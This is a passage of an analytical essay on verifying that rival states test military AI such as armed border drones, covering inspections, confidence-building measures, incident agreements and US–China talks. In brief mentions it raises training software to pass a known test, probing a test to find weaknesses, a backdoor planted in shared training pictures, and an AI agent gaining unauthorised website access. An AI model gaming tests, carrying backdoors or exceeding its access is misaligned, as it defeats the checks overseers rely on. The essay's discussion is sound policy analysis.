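Choosing the pictures is also difficult. If the ministry sees them beforehand, it can train the software to pass. If it doesn't, the neighbour can use the test to look for weaknesses, by changing the camouflage slightly each time and watching the score. Releasing only a pass or a fail, and limiting the number of tests, would reduce this risk, but the neighbour would also learn less about how the drone behaves.

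A narrower check may be easier. Suppose the ministry declares that its drone now waits for an operator before firing. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the part that releases the weapon and a checkpoint that controls which commands can reach it. They could trace the firing command back to the operator, while the ministry kept its camera, navigation and recognition software closed to them. He concedes that engineers would have to redesign many existing systems to separate the parts this way. The neighbour would learn nothing about the winter trials, but it could confirm that a person had a chance to stop a bad shot.

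### Watching from outside

States already watch each other's test ranges by satellite, without needing permission. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that a country developing powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing that would be difficult to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they combine such intelligence with routine inspections of the sites where armies develop and test these systems.

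Earlier verification looked for tests that a treaty forbids, whereas here a state must establish that its rival skipped a test. An empty test range is poor evidence of that, because the rival may have tested at another range, in an ally's mountains or in a simulator. Satellites also can't see engineers in an office running the software on a hundred thousand pictures.

A careful ministry can give rivals evidence of its testing by flying its winter trials in the open. A dishonest ministry could fake such trials by having pilots fly the drones remotely, but this would take most of the winter. If it had skipped the real trials to save four months, it would have little reason to spend those months faking them. Long outdoor trials are therefore much better evidence than a report, which an official can write in an afternoon.

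The neighbour can also watch the drones on patrol. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human operator, or for more separate swarms than an army would have people to control. These are signs of autonomy rather than poor testing, but border guards could also count how often a drone crosses the border by mistake or loses its way. If they watch 300 patrols and see no drone stray, the usual statistical bound puts the rate of straying below about 1 per cent. They will learn far less about whether the drones shoot skiers, because the drones seldom meet any, and sending skiers towards the border to find out would endanger them.

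### Why a state may refuse inspection

Even a defense ministry that completed all its tests may not want to prove it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, or the first state will cheat. But they may also reveal information that would help the monitoring state in a war. If they reveal too much, the monitoring state will do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

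The temptation to cheat sets a minimum for the chance that monitoring reveals cheating, and the value of the secrets that inspection exposes sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors need a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat, but anything above 40 per cent would expose too many secrets, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

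Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They therefore argue that the danger of exposing secrets prevents agreements more than distrust does. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use the inspections to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The limits on large warships were more successful because governments could check them by ordinary spying.

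A drone's test report is especially sensitive because tests are meant to find weaknesses. If the report shows that the drone can't recognise people in snow, an enemy who reads it knows when to attack and what to wear. But states are much less tempted to skip a winter trial than to build a secret nuclear weapon, so inspectors can accept a lower chance of detecting a skipped trial. They also don't need the whole report. The dates of the trials, the number of flights and the weather would show that the state had tested in snow, and it could keep the scores secret. However, the more of the report the state withholds, the more easily it could pass off a useless trial as a good one.

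In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and spread throughout the economy. Inspectors would probably have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which would expose military and commercial secrets. This is a strong objection to inspecting every large AI model, but a weaker one to inspecting an armed drone already on patrol, which is clearly military. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to agree on standards, such as separate hardware or safety protocols, that would keep military AI recognisable. A sealed test log could be one such standard.

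Better technology won't necessarily remove the dilemma. An article in War on the Rocks argues that progress on one verification problem can make another worse. If the neighbour's inspectors use AI to study the trial videos, it will help them spot a staged test, but also work out the range of the drone's camera.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make an agreement between rivals possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to accept light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. For example, a minister who took office after winter trials were skipped might find it easier to let inspectors see the test records.

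### Does software change too fast to verify?

An army might replace its drones' software every month. The version inspectors meant to check may be gone by the time they have arranged a visit, and a treaty that takes years to negotiate may describe technology that no longer exists. This is a good reason not to base an agreement on inspecting particular versions.

Test processes change more slowly than the software they test. A test range, a trained staff and a rule that no version flies without a test can outlast dozens of updates. Suppose a defence ministry releases a new software version every month for each of three drone models, or 36 a year, and seals a test record for each version. At the end of the year, foreign inspectors choose ten versions at random and ask for their records. The inspectors can check whether the ministry follows its own rule without having to understand any of the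 software.

Some aspects of behaviour also change slowly. The ministry can't use an update to change the drone's speed, weapons or need for a runway, and operators have to retrain if it stops waiting for their permission to fire. But a single update can change overnight what the software identifies as a rocket team, and outsiders won't notice until it makes a mistake. The reply is therefore only partly convincing for behaviour.

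Governments can quickly weaken a testing process, as the Pentagon did when it cut its test office in 2025. Other states could learn of the cut because the memo ordering it was public. If a test range in a more secretive country lost half its engineers, other states would need regular visits to find out.

### How good the checks must be

Suppose 10 per cent of a state's AI systems went into service untested, and a check always recognises an untested system. If inspectors check *n* systems chosen at random from a long, complete list, the chance that they find at least one untested system is 1 − 0.9^*n*.

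| Systems checked | Chance of finding at least one untested system |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 29 | 95% |

Random checks like these are good at revealing that a state routinely skips tests, but they can easily miss a single untested system. If the border drone were the only untested system on a list of 100, 29 checks would have a 29 per cent chance of picking it. The neighbour should therefore insist on checking the drones it fears most, and select only the remaining checks at random.

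An honest state can also fail a check, because armies lose records and instruments break. If each check wrongly failed 5 per cent of properly tested systems, an honest state would have a 77 per cent chance of failing at least one of 29 checks. A single failure should therefore lead to a second look before any accusation.

The neighbour also has to decide how much to trust a state that passes the whole inspection. In the milder version of the two-state game, it needed to be 70 per cent confident that its rival tested fully before it would do the same. Let *p* be its confidence before the inspection and *c* the share of bypassers that the inspection catches, and suppose that honest states pass 95 per cent of the time. After a pass, Bayes' rule puts its confidence at

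0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

Setting this equal to 0.7 gives the value of *c* that the inspection needs.

| Confidence before the inspection | Share of bypassers it must catch | Confidence if the state fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | about 60% | 8% |
| 30% | about 83% | 3% |
| 10% | about 95% | under 1% |

Nobody has measured how well any of these methods would catch states that bypass testing, so the estimates here are guesses. A declaration alone would catch hardly any. If states that bypass testing pass as often as honest ones, a pass should not change a neighbour's confidence. Fingerprints alone would catch few more, because they can't show whether the test was adequate.

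An observed trial is more useful. Ten flights in snow would expose the border drone's fault 89 per cent of the time, but many drones that skipped their tests will have no fault that common. If half of them have one, the trial catches about 45 per cent of bypassers, and a pass raises the neighbour's confidence from 50 per cent to 63. Adding a check of sealed test records that catches half of bypassers, independently of the trial, raises the share caught to about 72 per cent, which is enough for a neighbour that starts at 50 per cent confidence. If satellite pictures of the range caught 40 per cent of the remaining bypassers, the total would rise to about 83 per cent. Honest states would still have to pass the whole package 95 per cent of the time.

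The best candidates are sealed records and trials of a drone that the observers choose, with fingerprints to connect both to the drones on the border. They could plausibly reach 60 per cent with technology that mostly exists, if the ministry let the inspectors in. Reaching 83 per cent is harder because the methods would have to fail independently, and a ministry that staged a convincing fake winter trial might fool both the satellites and the sealed records. The secure test computer might help one day, but no government can rely on it yet.

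If the ministry starts with only 30 per cent confidence in a neighbour, that neighbour is probably a bitter rival, whose officers the ministry least wants on its range. The ministry might do better to accept a weaker inspection and repeat it. If an inspection catches 60 per cent of bypassers, a pass would raise the ministry's confidence from 30 per cent to about 50. A second pass the following winter would raise it to about 70, provided that the second inspection was still 60 per cent likely to catch a bypasser that had passed the first.

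## Agreements that need no inspection, and whether to help a rival test

Even a weak inspection needs the ministry's permission, and on a tense border the ministry may never give it. Without anyone visiting a test range, the two states can still agree on how their drones behave and what the governments tell each other. In 2021, CNAS listed confidence-building measures of this kind for military AI as ideas to examine rather than recommendations. These measures act at different points between the skipped test and a war. A promise to test might reduce faults in the drones. Rules about where and how drones fly reduce the number of people endangered by the remaining faults, and a quick warning makes the neighbour less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

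### Promises about testing

The easiest measure is a public statement. The minister could announce, for example, that no armed drone will patrol the border without winter trials. The neighbour would learn little from this alone, but CNAS points out that it may help inside the ministry, because a test officer under pressure to hurry can quote the minister's own words. CNAS also warns that a statement can seem insincere and damage the norm if the state's actions plainly contradict it.

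A state's promise to test its military AI is more convincing when it spends money on testing. A minister who plans to skip winter trials has little reason to build a cold-weather range and hire 200 engineers to run it. By that standard, American statements about rigorous testing became less convincing when the Pentagon cut its test office. Chinese statements are hard to judge because outsiders see little of what the PLA spends on testing.

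A state can also publish its test procedures while keeping the results secret. CNAS compares this to how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to hold strict reviews but not releasing its own. The neighbour could compare a detailed procedure with what it observes from outside. If the ministry's rules require four months of winter trials, and satellites first photographed the drone on a range in June, it can't have finished them by early January. If it appeared on the border then, somebody must have skipped or waived a test.

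Shared standards would go further by giving "fully tested" the same meaning in both countries. For example, both countries might require 300 trials without a failure, spread over the seasons and terrain the drone will meet. CNAS concedes that nobody could enforce or verify such standards and expects them to appeal mainly to states that already agree with each other.

These measures address the first two links of the argument, the decision to cut testing and the faults that result. In the milder version of the two-state game, they could help raise a state's confidence in its rival to 70 per cent, the level at which the state prefers to test fully. In the harsher version, where being first is worth much more, they would achieve almost nothing.

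### Rules for drones that meet

Suppose the border drone can see and shoot up to three kilometres. If both states keep armed drones five kilometres behind the line, a drone that mistakes the neighbour's ski patrol for a rocket team can't hit it. The drone still has the fault and still endangers shepherds on its own side, but it can't accidentally kill soldiers across the border. The ministry can watch the five-kilometre strip with unarmed drones.

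Such off-limits areas are politically difficult because a government that withdraws its drones from a valley may seem to be giving up its claim to the land. CNAS thinks the idea has the best chance where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

China and India have a similar agreement in the Himalayas, signed in 1996, which bars either side from opening fire within two kilometres of the line that separates their forces. In June 2020 their soldiers fought there anyway, mostly with clubs and stones, and at least 24 men died. CNAS judges that the agreements failed to prevent the conflict but probably kept the number of deaths down, because both sides generally avoided firearms. A soldier can remember not to shoot during a brawl, but a drone follows the rule only if engineers have built it in and the drone can still locate the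 line when someone jams its satellite navigation.

Another proposal is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or a radio signal, so that a patrol knows whether a human is likely to respond to a wave or a call. CNAS compares this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath, but a patrol couldn't confirm the mark by looking, because autonomy is a software setting. If patrols keep well away from drones marked as autonomous, an army could mark all its drones that way to keep rival patrols out of a valley. Even an accurate mark could mislead, since operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems would do. Marking therefore looks like the weakest of these proposals, at least until armies agree on what the marks mean.

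The most developed proposal is an international agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. It would set rules such as keeping 500 metres apart, answering radio calls and turning back at the border. Inspectors wouldn't need to read any code, because the other side could see when a drone broke these rules.

One possible rule is that autonomous systems fire only after being fired on. CNAS calls this a "shoot-second posture" and suggests that a state could announce it without waiting for a treaty. If every state followed it, no autonomous system would start a fight. The rule suits uncrewed systems well because an army that loses a drone to the first shot loses money but no crew.

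A drone that is only allowed to shoot second still has to recognise that it is under fire. Suppose each drone mistakes something harmless, such as hail, for gunfire once in 10,000 encounters. If two drones meet 20 times a day, one of them will shoot first by mistake about once every 250 days. The armies would have to test for that fault as well, so the rule can't replace testing.

CNAS prefers rules that a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. The submarine rules of the early twentieth century instead endangered those who obeyed them. The law of prize, which governed the capture of ships in war, required attackers to provide for the safety of crews. A submarine that surfaced to comply could easily be sunk, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed in the First World War. A rule that makes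 armed drones identify themselves before firing would probably fail in a war too, though it might hold on a tense border in peacetime.

### What the 1972 agreement achieved

The model for these rules is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

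Most accounts treat the agreement as a success. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. CNAS is right to refer more cautiously to its "perceived success", because relations between the two governments also improved in the early 1970s, and nobody can count the collisions that would have happened without the agreement. The agreement also didn't stop deliberate contact. In February 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

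The agreement therefore seems to have worked best against incidents that neither government wanted. Drone accidents are also unwanted by both sides, so a similar agreement may help prevent them, though it may help less at a border where one side objects to the other's drones being there at all.

The United States and China have copied parts of the model, with poorer results. They signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998, but in April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. In 2014 they added rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. The Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. This is the American count, and China blames American surveillance flights near its coast.

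Uncrewed systems have already caused trouble between the American and Chinese navies. In December 2016 a Chinese warship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the drone's mother ship was nearby. China returned it five days later. To handle incidents like this, the two countries need rules about who may touch, tow or fire on an uncrewed vessel.

The consultations can also stop when political relations worsen, which is when an accident is most likely to look like an attack. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that they stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, kept up their talks through much of the hostility of the early 1980s.

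The US and Chinese militaries have resumed talks. According to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, officers met from 18 to 20 November to review how the 2014 rules had worked that year. A separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These meetings would be a natural place to add rules for autonomous systems. Chinese officers have shown some interest. CNAS cites a 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, called for confidence-building measures on military AI and used the 1972 agreement as an example.

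### Warning the other side before it is too late

A hotline lets the minister tell his neighbour that the drone malfunctioned, but he would say the same after a deliberate attack. The call is more useful as a chance for the neighbour to request, for example, the drone's pictures or an order to ground the other drones. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

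A warning before the accident is much more convincing. Suppose the drone's operators lose contact with it and warn the neighbour that it may cross the line within 20 minutes. A government planning an attack would rarely give up surprise. Assume that warnings come before half of all accidents but only 1 per cent of deliberate strikes. With well-tested drones in a crisis week, a warning then lowers the neighbour's estimate of the chance that a strike was deliberate from 95 per cent to 29 per cent. Grounding the drones afterwards only lowered it to 83 per cent. An early warning therefore largely solves the careful owner's problem, which is that its accidents look deliberate because its drones are known to be well tested.

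The warning has to arrive quickly. If six offices in turn each take five minutes to approve it, it arrives after half an hour, too late for a neighbouring commander who has only ten minutes to decide. A direct line between the two border commands that a duty officer is allowed to use would probably save more lives than another line between the capitals. The drawback is that the neighbour learns how often the drones lose contact, which an enemy could exploit.

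The United States and the Soviet Union set a nuclear precedent in September 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, as it saw fit. Neither had to prove that it had done so. In a similar agreement on armed drones, each side could promise to warn the other of incidents and to test its own drones in its own way.

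### What states have agreed so far

Existing agreements on military AI say little about testing, and those that mention it are not binding.

| Agreement | Who has joined | What it says on testing | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | States should test rigorously throughout a system's life | No |
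| Declaration of the REAIM summit, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China | Stresses the importance of robust testing | No |
| Planned UN instrument on autonomous weapons | 128 states may take part | Not settled | Not settled |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | United States and China | Nothing in the published wording | A joint announcement, not a treaty |
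| Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement, November 2026 | United States and China | Nothing reported | Unwritten |

The Political Declaration has the most specific clause, which asks states to test a military AI system within its defined uses and to monitor systems that keep learning so that their safety features don't degrade. A ministry that tested a drone only in summer and then used it in winter would be acting against this clause. But the United States drew up the declaration under President Biden, and the Trump administration's strategy treats testing mainly as a cause of delay, so it is unclear how much weight the United States still gives the declaration.

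REAIM is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. About 60 states, including the United States, supported the text of the 2024 summit in Seoul. Only 35 supported the text of the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, and the United States was not among them. China had not supported the Seoul text. The United States and China, whose drones are the most likely to meet in a crisis, are therefore the least committed to these texts.

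The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the convention works by consensus. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

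That leaves a group of government experts with two years of work, and they may recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But if the reported September changes survive, the text will not require weapons to work predictably and reliably, and even a binding version would add little on testing.

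Existing law gives states some reason to test military AI. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and a lawyer can hardly judge that for an autonomous drone without test results. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts such reviews under its own policy.

The US–China channel is the most directly relevant to the risk of one side misreading an accident. On 25 and 26 September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up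 work on military crisis communications.

Neither statement defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on when to notify each other. Otherwise, Washington could honestly deny an intrusion that an American company had not yet reported. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites. If most incidents are of that kind, the channel will mainly handle civilian accidents. The governments would need the military lines for an accident such as a drone shooting a patrol.

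Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be the first item on testing in any of the US–China arrangements. It concerns commercial models, but the armed forces on both sides have shown interest in using those, so the exchange could still matter to them.

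After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then says that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second phrase covers much less. If a drone decides to fire on a ski patrol, that is a military decision, but few people would call the shot a major military action.

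VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is a sign that both leaders see a shared danger, but a commander on a border couldn't rely on it.

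### Should a state help its rival test?

If every measure on testing succeeded, each state would face rival drones that had fewer accidents but fought better. CNAS identifies this improvement in a rival's weapons as the main drawback of publishing test procedures and sharing standards, but does not say whether it is a greater danger than the accidents.

The two-state game allows a rough comparison of them. The neighbour loses 20 points in an accident, and full testing cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 2. If the neighbour's help led the ministry to test fully, the neighbour's expected loss would fall by 1.6 points. If the improved drones would also make the neighbour lose an extra 30 points in a war, helping is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 5 per cent. If each accident also had a 3 per cent chance of starting a war in which the neighbour lost 500 points, helping would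 reduce its expected loss by another 1.2 points, and the limit would rise to about 9 per cent.

The states most likely to misread each other's accidents are also the most likely to fight, so they have the least reason to help each other avoid those accidents. Such help is well worth giving between neighbors that are unlikely to go to war.

The neighbour could lose from helping even if no war came. In the earlier bargaining example, state A had an 85 per cent chance of winning if its drones worked in winter and 35 per cent if they didn't. If both sides knew that the drones worked, A would demand at least 0.75 of the disputed territory, compared with 0.25 if both knew that they failed. By helping A to repair them, B would make its own bargaining position much worse. Few drones would change the odds of winning that much, but a general could reasonably oppose sharing test methods.

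On the other hand, an enemy's unreliable weapon is a doubtful advantage. The neighbour can't count on the drone failing when that would help him, and it may fail by shooting at his soldiers in peacetime. Its owners may also be overconfident because they don't know about the fault. Helping them find it might make them more cautious, at least until they repair it.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would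 hear it. It isn't clear how much the speech influenced them, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control over their generals.

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) studies such cases and argues that the technology matters as well as relations between the governments. An official can explain the idea of a simple lock in a speech. More complex safety systems require long contact between engineers, who may give away secrets about the weapon while explaining how to protect it, so the two sides need much more trust.

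Later cases fit this fairly well. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia protect its warheads with equipment such as secure railway wagons and armoured blankets, which needed little discussion of how the warheads worked. The United States reportedly declined to share lock technology with China in the 1990s. Exchanges on nuclear security between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

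Pakistan shows that the receiving state may also refuse help. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons. But Pakistani officials were wary of American locks, fearing a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapons.

Experts sometimes continue to cooperate after their governments stop. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation, the United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed the official work. Experts from both countries still met there for two days in July 2026. Such meetings are easy to continue because they are not binding, but this also limits what they can achieve.

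The nuclear comparison makes the case for sharing test methods look stronger than it is. A lock stops a nuclear weapon from going off without permission but doesn't help it reach its target. At most, leaders who trust the lock may feel safe spreading their weapons over more bases. Testing can also improve a weapon's performance, because the same fault often makes a weapon both dangerous and ineffective. For example, a drone that mistakes skiers for rocket teams endangers the skiers and wastes ammunition, so fixing the fault also makes it a better weapon.

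### What can be shared cheaply

Some knowledge about testing does resemble the lock. It prevents accidents in peacetime but gives an army little extra strength in war.

| Knowledge | How it makes the rival's drones safer | What the rival gains in war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many clean trials support a claim | Its officials stop trusting short tests | Little |
| What a drone should do when it loses contact | Fewer drones stray or fire after a ceasefire | Little |
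| Reports of past accidents | It looks for the same faults in its own drones | Some, because the reports reveal weaknesses |
| Winter pictures for testing recognition software | It finds the fault that endangers ski patrols | Better targeting |
| Methods for attacking AI systems in tests | It finds sabotage and weak points | Ways to attack the sender's drones |

A state loses almost nothing by publishing everything in the first two rows. Much of it is already public. Statistics textbooks cover the arithmetic of clean trials, and anyone can read the Pentagon's guidebook on testing AI. Civilian scientists could work together on similar questions. CNAS compares this to the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975, though it notes that civilian findings on AI safety can also improve weapons.

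The help in the last two rows is risky for both sides. The ministry would have good reason to refuse a free collection of winter pictures from its neighbour, because the neighbour could have planted a backdoor in them. Like the Pakistani officials, it would prefer help it could check for itself. A written method is safer in this respect than data or software.

Shared knowledge also helps only a state that lacks it. The ministry knew about winter trials and skipped them to save four months, so the neighbour would gain more from showing it how to test faster. The simplest way, which gives away no secrets, is to cut some summer flights and keep the winter ones.
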